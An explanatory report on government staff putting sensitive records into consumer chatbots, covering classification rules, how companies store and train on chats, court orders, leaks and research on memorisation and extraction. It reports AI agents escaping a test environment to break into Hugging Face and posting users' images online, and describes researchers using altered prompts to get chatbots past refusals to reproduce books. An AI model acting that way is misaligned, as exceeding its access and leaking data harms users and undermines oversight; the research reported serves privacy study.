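# Government employees who put sensitive information into consumer AI chatbots, and how governments have responded

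## Consumer chatbots, workplace AI services and restricted information

An AI chatbot is an online service that uses a computer model to reply to requests written in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are among the best known. Since OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, government employees have used chatbots to summarise, translate and draft text, and some have given them documents that the law or office rules forbid sharing outside the office. Governments have responded with bans, their own AI services, software that inspects outgoing text, and written guidance.

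Suppose a caseworker in a child welfare office has to summarise a forty-page file on a family in two pages by noon. The caseworker signs in to a chatbot with a personal account, pastes in the whole file and asks for a shorter version. This sends a complete copy of the file to the company that runs the chatbot, including the children's names, the mother's medical history and the name of the neighbour who complained. All of it is part of the prompt, which is everything a user sends to the chatbot, whether typed, pasted or uploaded as a file.

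The agency controls only its own copy. The conversation is in the caseworker's personal account, so the caseworker can reread or delete it, even after leaving for another job, but the agency cannot open it. The agency can ask the company to delete the text but has no contract to enforce. It also cannot check who at the company has looked at the file, or correct the company's copy if the original turns out to be wrong. If the mother asks who has her records, the agency will unknowingly give her a wrong answer.

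When an employee enters sensitive information into a consumer chatbot, the agency most likely never finds out. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, ran into this problem in 2024. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* notes that browsing logs show an employee's visit to the ChatGPT website, but not what the employee typed or what ChatGPT replied. To do more than count visits, an agency can install a network block, which stops work devices from reaching a named website or service, or data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data leaving the organisation and warns, logs or blocks when the data looks sensitive.

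### Who signed the contract

The caseworker used a consumer chatbot, which is an AI chat service that a person reaches through a personal account, whether free or paid for by the user. The individual, not the employer, accepts the terms, which the chatbot company wrote for the general public. An approved AI service is a tool that an employer has bought or built for its staff, under a contract or on systems that it controls. The employer can use the contract to set how long the supplier keeps prompts, where it stores them and whether it may train on them.

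European data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions, under a contract that the law requires. The supplier of an approved service normally acts as the agency's processor. The company behind a consumer chatbot sets its own purposes, within its published terms, so the family's file has reached a second controller that the agency never chose. OVIC reached much the same view under Victorian law, concluding that OpenAI alone controlled any further use of what the worker had entered. That slightly overstates OpenAI's control, since account holders can usually change some privacy settings, but the employee, rather than the agency, manages those settings.

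None of this depends on the model. A company can run the same trained model behind a free website and a service under government contract, and the caseworker might get nearly the same summary from either. The differences are in the contract, the computers that run the model and the rules for storing text, none of which an employee sees on the screen. Similar product names make the services even harder to tell apart. *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, warns federal staff that public and enterprise tools may look and feel alike. For example, Microsoft Copilot is a public web tool for individuals, while Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise product that some agencies use.

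Australia's Department of Finance runs Microsoft 365 Copilot inside its own protected network and lets staff use it with information up to PROTECTED, the level just below SECRET. In tools outside that network, they may enter nothing above OFFICIAL, the marking for routine business. The department's rules of March and April 2026, as reported in IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, put Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat under the same restriction as ChatGPT, so employees have to distinguish between two Microsoft products whose names differ by one word. Under those rules, employees must choose a tool according to the data's classification, even if they only want a summary.

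Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. The term covers consumer chatbots and many other tools, such as browser writing assistants. In *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, the Digital Transformation Agency argues that restrictive policies lead employees to use such tools without the organisation's knowledge. This is one reason it advises agencies to allow public tools for routine information.

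### What kinds of information are at stake

Whether the caseworker has broken a rule depends on what the file contained. One document can fall into several of the categories below.

| Kind of information | Usual labels | Main laws and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | SECRET, TOP SECRET; also CONFIDENTIAL in the US and PROTECTED in Australia | US: Executive Order 13526 and the Atomic Energy Act. UK: Official Secrets Act 1989. Australia: Protective Security Policy Framework |
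| Restricted | US: controlled unclassified information (CUI), older papers "for official use only". UK: OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Australia: OFFICIAL: Sensitive | US: Executive Order 13556 and the 2016 CUI rule. UK: Government Security Classifications Policy. Australia: Protective Security Policy Framework |
| Personal data | Often none | EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). UK: UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018. Australia: Privacy Act 1988, plus state laws |
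| Commercial secrets | "Commercial in confidence" and similar | Trade-secret law, confidentiality clauses in contracts |

Classified material is the hardest to paste into a public website. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy*, British SECRET information belongs on secure networks with dedicated physical infrastructure, so an employee would have to transfer it manually to a computer with internet access. Restricted information, which is not classified as secret but which rules or law keep inside an organisation, is on the same laptop as the browser, so an employee can paste it in directly.

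In the United States, agencies long used their own labels for this middle category, such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified". The National Archives' *CUI History* recounts that similar information could carry different labels, while dissimilar information could share one. President Obama's Executive Order 13556 of November 2010 replaced these labels with a single programme, and the detailed rule followed in 2016. eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the online text of that rule, defines CUI as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. An agency head's general wish for discretion is not enough. Agencies must also review documents from before 14 November 2016 and re-mark those that qualify,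 a duty listed under "legacy materials". An old "for official use only" stamp therefore strongly suggests that a document needs care, but does not establish that it is CUI.

An industry source told Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, that contractors often do not know exactly what counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. Pending federal rules would require these contractors to report unauthorised access to CUI within 72 hours of discovering it.

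Britain places most government information in one broad tier, OFFICIAL, where a compromise should cause no more than moderate damage. Staff add -SENSITIVE when the material is not for public release and would interest hostile actors, activists or the media. The Cabinet Office accepts that exposing such material could, in exceptional cases, threaten a life, as might happen with the new address of a family hiding from a violent relative. OFFICIAL papers often carry no marking, but the duty of confidentiality still applies to them.

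Australia's OFFICIAL: Sensitive marking resembles the British and American ones, but since August 2023 it has formally been a security classification. It replaced "For Official Use Only" in 2018, and its handling requirements stayed the same when it became a classification. In Britain, -SENSITIVE is still an extra marking within a tier, and American CUI is by definition unclassified, so a similar document can be classified in Australia but not in the United States. The Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025) ties each level to the damage that a release could do. For OFFICIAL: Sensitive, the damage is "limited", which can include losses of $10 million to $100 million to Defence assets, or harm to a person that does not endanger life. Typical examples are procurement details and standard operating procedures.

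The Defence guide also warns that OFFICIAL: Sensitive material attracts spies because there is a lot of it and it is easier to reach, and that someone who gathered enough of it could piece together strategic intelligence. One pasted procedure may matter little, but a chatbot company that receives pastes from thousands of officials could, in principle, build up the kind of collection that worries the department.

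Information with any of these markings can include personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable living person. A caseworker who deletes the names from a file may therefore still be sharing personal data. OVIC stressed that the remaining details, combined with other sources, can reveal who the people are. For example, a file about the only family with triplets in a small town could identify them without naming them. European and British law sets stricter conditions for special categories of personal data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and a child welfare file is likely to contain several of them.

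A low security marking does not give staff permission to put information into a consumer chatbot. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Information classification, handling and security guide*, almost all personal information the ministry holds is classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest British tier, but privacy law still applies to it in full. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) prohibits federal staff from entering OFFICIAL: Sensitive material into public tools, and separately prohibits them from entering personal information.

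Agencies receive companies' commercial secrets through tenders, inspections and licence applications. Trade-secret law in the United States and the European Union protects a secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If one employee pasted a company's secret into a chatbot, the company would not necessarily lose that protection, but a company that let the practice continue would find its claim harder to defend in court. A government employee who pastes in a bidder's prices may also break the agency's promise of confidentiality to the bidder, even if the government's own markings allow the information to be shared.

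### Four events behind the word "leak"

Reports often describe any episode of this kind as a leak, and the word runs together four events that can happen separately.

Disclosure happens when the caseworker presses Enter and the text reaches the company. Retention means that the company keeps the prompts and answers; how long and in what form depends on the product and the settings. Training on user data means that the company uses people's chats to adjust a later model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Shortening the family's file does not change the parameters of the model that does it. Any training happens later, as a separate process, if the company does it at all. Exposure happens when someone outside both the agency and the company obtains the text.

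Training can expose a conversation. A model can store specific passages from its training data so that they can be reproduced, which researchers call memorisation, and a user may then get it to output them, which they call extraction. A conversation can also be exposed without training if the company retains it, because a thief can steal the caseworker's password or an intruder can break into the company's servers. A company may also train on a conversation that no outsider ever recovers. Evidence that a company retained a conversation is therefore weak evidence that it trained on it, and evidence of training is weak evidence that an outsider recovered it.

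The law often applies to disclosure alone. Under the GDPR, a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it, is a personal data breach even if nobody publishes or misuses the data afterwards. The Dutch data protection authority applies the same reasoning to chatbots. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority considers it a major privacy violation in itself when an employee shares patients' medical data with a technology company. Such sharing may also trigger breach notification, the legal duty to tell a regulator, and sometimes the people affected, about the breach.

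OVIC took a similar approach in Victoria. The investigators found that the worker had disclosed personal information to OpenAI without authority, but made no finding that OpenAI had trained on it or that any outsider had seen it. They found that the department, not the worker, had formally breached Victoria's Information Privacy Principle 4.1, which requires an organisation to take reasonable steps against misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The department had no controls aimed at chatbots. An agency with good controls might not have breached the principle, even if one employee had disobeyed them.

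Under British security policy, information can be compromised even if no person reads it. The Cabinet Office's definition of a compromise includes exposing information, intentionally or not, to a system or device without the appropriate clearance or need-to-know and without a legitimate business need. Because this is policy and not statute, a breach usually leads to discipline. Most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 require a damaging disclosure in a listed field such as defence or intelligence.

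Putting CUI into a consumer chatbot to shorten a report can be an unauthorised disclosure, even though American agencies may share CUI for any lawful government purpose. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* includes in its definition any release that violates safeguarding or dissemination controls, even an unintentional one, and those controls apply whatever the employee's motive. Under the eCFR text, agencies should also have a written agreement, whenever feasible, before they share CUI outside the executive branch, and a consumer account does not provide one. Guidance from ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the programme, requires every agency to have a process for investigating misuse, with sanctions that depend on the law governing the particular information.

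Not every paste is a violation, since an Australian official may put routine OFFICIAL text into ChatGPT if their agency's policy allows it. The personal data in the caseworker's file is enough to make sharing it a violation, which occurs as soon as the file is sent. Deleting the conversation or switching off training afterwards can make the other three events less likely, but the company has already received the file.

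## What happens to text after a consumer chatbot receives it

When the caseworker sends the file, it passes through several systems at the chatbot company, and more than one can keep a copy. OpenAI's help pages and privacy policy describe most of the steps for ChatGPT. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot handle text in much the same order, but their default settings and time limits differ.

### From the browser to the account history

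The browser encrypts the file before sending it, which stops other people on the network from reading it. OpenAI's servers have to decrypt the file before the model can process it, so the encryption does not hide it from the company. The model uses the file and the caseworker's request to produce the summary. If the caseworker then asks for a shorter version, the service usually has to feed the earlier text to the model again, because the model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next.

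Under its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, OpenAI collects the user's IP address, the time of the request, the type of device and a general location along with the file. Many offices have their own IP addresses, so these details could connect a file to a particular agency even if the caseworker had signed up privately and deleted the agency's name from the text. If the caseworker signed up with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, for example so the employer can add it to a business subscription. The agency would not learn from this what the caseworker had pasted into the account.

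According to OpenAI's help page on consumer services, the company stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. An agency that must keep its records in one country therefore cannot be sure that a file in an employee's personal account will stay in that country.

OpenAI keeps the conversation in the caseworker's history until the caseworker deletes it, even if it has been archived. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user has also saved in the account's file library, and files in a project stay until someone deletes the file or the project. A caseworker who uploads the family's file as a PDF and then deletes the conversation may therefore leave the PDF in the account. Ordinary chats can also create "memories", which ChatGPT uses to personalise later answers, and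 the user manages those separately.

### Automated checks and human readers

OpenAI reserves the right to monitor anything users submit, to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Chatbot companies do most of this monitoring with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden content such as threats or the sexual exploitation of children. A child protection file describes abuse in detail, so it may be more likely than an ordinary office document to trigger a classifier by mistake. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to keep content longer if it bans the content or the account for breaking its rules.

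Some people can read chats too. On its consumer help page, current in early December 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and outside contractors may open a user's content:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to answer a support request or fix a fault;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve the models, unless the user has opted out.

Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and logs each time they open something. The company does not say how many conversations people read, and it advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use.

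In an October 2025 guide to the safety of young users, OpenAI explained that its systems and "trained reviewers" look for signs of serious self-harm in teenagers' chats and may then alert a parent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes what the operators of a covert influence campaign asked for in their prompts, including an instruction to leave China's leader out of the images. These cases show that the company can read a user's exact instructions in a stored conversation when it has a reason to. They are unusual, though, and don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI routinely reads government paperwork.

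### Selection for training

Personal accounts on ChatGPT's Free plan and its paid Plus and Pro plans share chats for training by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out.

The switch is in ChatGPT's settings, under "Data controls", and is called "Improve the model for everyone". For a signed-in user, it applies on every device. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn it off separately in each browser. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company will not train on new conversations after the user opts out. Opting out does not withdraw anything pasted earlier, such as a case file.

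The switch also has exceptions. If the caseworker clicks the thumbs-up button on the summary, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the forty-page file, even with the switch off. Separate controls cover voice chats and some of the material that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collects from a programmer's working files. People who use a personal account for Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive work, cannot opt out during those sessions. OpenAI says it needs the material to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Those users might well include an information security officer at a public agency.

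A chat eligible for training may never enter a training set. OpenAI says it "may" use content and does not disclose what share it selects. Before training, it takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data and separates the text from the user's account. Selecting a chat for training creates a copy that the user can no longer access, even if no model repeats the text.

### Deletion and what survives it

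When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen immediately, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons. Deletion also does not remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account.

Suppose the caseworker pastes the file on 1 March with the default settings and deletes the chat on 10 March. OpenAI should erase the account's copy by about 9 April. If it had already prepared a training copy by 10 March, it can keep that copy indefinitely, since neither the privacy policy nor the help pages set a time limit. The caseworker cannot find out whether such a copy exists. OpenAI promises not to re-identify this data unless the law requires it, which protects the account holder reasonably well. The family is less protected because their names were in the text itself, so their privacy depends on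 how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details from it.

ChatGPT's "temporary chats" avoid some of this. They do not appear in the user's history or create memories, and OpenAI does not use them to train models, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Putting the family's file in a temporary chat would therefore have been less harmful. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings.

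### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used not to train its models on consumer users' chats unless the user gave permission or Anthropic had flagged the chat for a safety review. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats. If a user agreed, Anthropic could keep new and resumed chats for up to five years. If the user declined, the existing 30-day retention period continued to apply. Anthropic justified the longer period by saying that data it collects today may go into a model it releases two years later. The change did not cover its services for businesses and governments.

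In Google's Gemini, one setting controls both storage and training. Under the terms of late 2025, Google turned it on by default for adults and kept their chats for 18 months unless they chose another period. Human reviewers, some employed by contractors, read a portion of the chats after Google had disconnected the chats from users' accounts. Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user had deleted the originals. When the setting was off, Google still kept new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service.

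In the same period, Microsoft's consumer Copilot stored conversations for 18 months by default. Users could opt out of training, but this did not shorten the storage period. Microsoft also allowed human reviewers to read some conversations, for example to check for breaches of its code of conduct.

| Chatbot and date of terms | Training on chats | Storage with training on | Storage with training off |
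|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late 2026 | On by default | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies can remain | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, August 2025 | User asked to choose | Up to 5 years | 30 days |
| Gemini, late 2025 | On by default for adults | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for human-reviewed chats | Up to 72 hours |
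| Copilot (consumer), late 2025 | On by default in many countries | 18 months by default | 18 months by default |

Telling staff to "turn off training" therefore has different effects in different products. In Gemini it cut storage from months to days, while in ChatGPT it leaves the stored chat in place, and the employee has to delete it separately. Companies also revise these terms often, so an agency that wants to know what happened to a particular file needs the terms that applied on the day of the upload.

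### How stored chats reach outsiders

A court can order a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete, and later to hand some of them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its journalism. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including those that users had asked it to delete. For several months, the 30-day limit did not apply to most consumer chats. If the caseworker had pasted the file into ChatGPT in June 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its training policies, so a chat could be preserved under the order and still be excluded from training.

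OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in late September 2025. In November, Wang ordered it to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million conversations and give the sample to the newspaper's side. OpenAI objected that almost all of these chats had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld Wang's decision in January 2026. A confidentiality order limited who could see the chats. Even so, lawyers and experts in a copyright dispute could examine conversations from users who had no part in it, and an agency whose papers were in the sample would probably never have known.

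OpenAI can also give information to the authorities without a court order. Its US privacy policy permits this to prevent fraud or other illegal activity, to protect public safety, or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. If another company buys OpenAI, or OpenAI goes bankrupt, users' data can pass to the new owner.

Users sometimes expose chats themselves. ChatGPT can create a web link to a conversation, which makes it easy to share with a colleague. In the summer of 2025, people found that Google was listing some of these conversations in its search results. Users had ticked a box to make the chats discoverable, though many seem not to have understood what it meant. OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025) records reports of thousands of searchable chats, and OpenAI quickly withdrew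 the option. The chats became public without a hack or any use in model training. A caseworker who shared a chat this way would have disclosed the family's information a second time, potentially to anyone who searched for their name.

At the end of October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a different risk from shared links, a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed. According to Willison (2026), an attacker could build a ChatGPT share link that extracted private data from the account of any signed-in person who opened it, or took actions in that person's name. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward for the discovery, which Willison thought low for such a serious flaw. An official whose chat history held months of pasted documents could have exposed them by clicking such a link, even without ever sharing a chat.

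Companies can also leave their own storage open. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Users' privacy settings would have made no difference. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company. The discovery came within days of DeepSeek's app becoming popular worldwide, when many officials may have been trying it for the first time.

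### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that stored material had also got out through its AI agents, which are models that can run code and use websites over many steps. The agents had taken images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, called it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

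OpenAI published the disclosure on a web page tracking a wider review of its agents' behaviour. It had begun the review after agents taking a test in July 2026 escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in the disclosure, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). The company had worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

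The agents could reach the images because OpenAI was holding them for training. Mills reports that the agents sent data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The images therefore leaked directly from stored training data, where automated systems could get at them. Much of the public worry about training concerns a different risk, that a finished model might memorise data and repeat it to a stranger.

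Press reports differ on whether the users had actively consented to training. The Brussels Times, with the Belgian news agency Belga, reported in *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) that they had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is safer because ChatGPT turns training on by default for personal accounts, and some of these users may never have seen the setting. Anyone else in the pictures would have had no setting to change.

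OpenAI had processed the images before the agents got hold of them. According to Constantin, the company first removes account details, and then a version of a tool called Privacy Filter strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said that it could not link the images back to user accounts. That is less reassuring for someone who photographed a page from a case file, because a face, a house or a line of handwriting may identify a person in a picture. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal details may survive the process, in a report that The Jerusalem Post also published as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

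De-identification lowers the chance that a stranger can trace an image to the person who uploaded it, but it also makes it hard to warn anyone. If OpenAI cannot tell whose images they were, it cannot write to those users, and they cannot tell their employers. An agency whose employee had uploaded one of the 53 images would have no way to learn that it had a breach to report. The employee would also have no way to find the image or get it back.

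The number of images the agents posted is uncertain. OpenAI counted 53 instances, which most news outlets reported as 53 images, but The Brussels Times noted that the figure could mean 53 users with several images each. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the pictures showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. It did say that they were posted before it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The Brussels Times dates the strengthening of OpenAI's test environment to August 2026, so the agents probably posted the images by the end of that month, at least several weeks before the public learned of it. In *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, Oreskovic (2026) could not establish whether the images were part of the Hugging Face incident.

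It is also unclear how many people saw the images. OpenAI said the links were not "publicly listed", which The Brussels Times reported as not publicly accessible. Anyone who has the address can normally open an unlisted link, so the images were hard to find by chance but not locked. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed indicates that any of them came from a government office. OpenAI expected its review to take months, and its staff were still finding unknown incidents in the agents' logs, so the late September count of 53 may not be final.

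OpenAI leaves business accounts out of training unless an administrator opts in, so images that a caseworker uploaded to a service the agency had bought on those terms would not normally have been in this data. However, Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI research organisation Transluce, told Mills it was plausible that an agent working for a business customer could reveal part of the sensitive information it had access to.

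## Whether a model can repeat what users typed, and how developers prevent it

If the caseworker's chat entered a training set, a later model might repeat parts of the family's file to a stranger. Researchers have shown that models can repeat some of their training text. The risk is much lower for a file pasted once than for text copied across thousands of websites, but it is hard to rule out for any particular file.

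### How training stores a passage

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Most adjustments help the model predict patterns that many texts share, such as grammar. Some also make one particular passage more likely. If enough of those adjustments build up, the model can produce the rest of the passage when given its opening words.

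The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will produce the passage in about 0.5% of attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 60% of attempts.

Repeated copies of a passage in the training data adjust a model's parameters in the same direction, and a larger model has more parameters in which to store the passage. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites early experiments in which models reproduced more of their training text as the number of copies or the size of the model increased.

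*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one only by memorising it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and more data did not raise the total. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained one model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity averages about 0.002 bits per token. At that average, the caseworker's forty-page file, roughly 25,000 tokens, would get about 48 bits, enough for six letters of plain text.

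In the same study, however, a model usually memorised the texts with the rarest words most. One model, trained mainly on English, could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token, even though Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the data. A model might similarly memorise a government file full of case numbers, surnames and internal acronyms. But the model that reproduced the Japanese sequence had only 20 million parameters and went through its data many times. When the researchers used much larger datasets, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages that were not in it.

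Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted test strings in the training data of a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Strings of rare tokens leaked most, and raising the number of copies of such a string from one to 16 doubled its measured risk. They also found that the model predicted a batch of text much better just after training on it, but lost much of that gain as training continued.

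### What counts as extraction

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. In most versions of the test, the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating the test gives the same result. Chatbots usually choose at random among several likely tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

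Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore asked how many attempts a user would need. Suppose that one attempt yields the passage with probability q. The attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

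If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With about 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%.

In one example, the usual test missed a passage because the 37th token of the continuation was only the model's second choice. When the model chose at random among likely tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average to get it.

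An attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number elsewhere. A sentence from an unpublished memo is harder to check. The formula gives the chance that the true sentence appears somewhere among 1,000 answers, but the attacker may be unable to tell which one it is. The test also starts from the passage's real opening, which an outsider may not know.

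A good model can also guess predictable text that it has never seen. To measure this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of a model, OLMo 2 32B, with similar passages from after that data ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorization.

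Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter definition. They would call a passage "extractably memorized" only if the model produces it with a probability too high to be explained by guessing, and if someone could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts would reliably recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least likely of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at 1,000 attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

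### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that a language model can repeat its training data, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They had the model generate a great deal of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), the extracted text included names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training data from public web pages, so this was not material that users had typed in private.

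In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant, which made it less likely to recite web pages, but the researchers disrupted that behaviour with an unusual, repetitive instruction. They spent about $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, confirming each one by finding it in a large collection of web text. If ChatGPT had repeated a private memo, they could not have confirmed it this way.

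More recent tests of commercial models have used books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any altered wording, and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many automatically altered versions of the request. Claude then produced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

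The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a commercial chatbot can store a very long text almost intact. The first Harry Potter novel is an extreme case, because the web contains many copies of it and many quotations from it.

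Developers may use chats in later stages of training, when they teach a model how to answer requests. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that models with downloadable parameters readily reproduce data from these stages. It estimates that a search for near-exact copies would have understated the amount at least tenfold, because many outputs differed from the originals in trivial ways.

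*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tested attacks on bots that handle specific tasks and keep a structured record of what each user wants. When the attacker supplied no part of a record, up to 67% of the individual values the bot produced, such as names, were real training data. At most 26% of the complete records were. A child welfare file would probably do less harm if it leaked in scattered pieces, because a surname alone does not connect a family with an allegation.

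### A memo pasted once

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what happened when the caseworker pasted text into a chatbot. They studied supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from example requests and replies. The model can use the request, but the training program scores only the reply. The researchers put invented secrets, such as four-digit codes, in the replies. In some examples, the request also contained the code, so the model could copy it. In others, they blanked out the code in the request, so the model had to learn to predict it.

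To test what the model had memorised, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. Their exposure score is log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank). It peaks at 13.29 when the true code ranks first, and is 1 when the code ranks in the middle, as it typically would by chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the median score for blanked-out codes reached the maximum by 16 appearances. For codes the model could copy, it was still below 1.2 after 64.

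If OpenAI fine-tuned a model on the caseworker's chat, the model could learn to copy the family's name from the request into the summary without storing it. This protection would not apply if a company instead trained on the whole conversation as ordinary text, because the model would then have to predict the file itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a general privacy guarantee, since they tested artificial codes and not real records.

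Researchers found that a model can partly memorize a secret that appears only once in its training data if it has to predict that secret. In a model that reads screenshots, blanked-out codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11. That puts the true code around 1,160th in a list of 20,000, which is better than chance but far from enough to extract it. When the researchers added other codes that appeared more often, the median for the codes that appeared once rose to 6.99. A developer that plants a few test secrets and finds no leak therefore cannot assume that real records are equally safe.

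Models may also retain names that appear only in the request. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital reports, then gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name, plus the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the name correctly 91 times after training, up from 25 before, but the number of different names stayed at 15. A model with 8 billion parameters dropped from 83 correct names to 48. Since the models got some names right before seeing the reports, common names and guessing probably explain part of the result. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it.

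A model is unlikely to repeat a memo word for word if one official pasted it once. The memo would be a tiny part of training data that contains trillions of tokens, and an outsider would probably need to know how it begins to extract it. Unusual names and reference numbers make it somewhat easier for the model to memorise. Repetition is also more likely if twenty colleagues paste the same briefing, or if someone publishes it and websites copy it.

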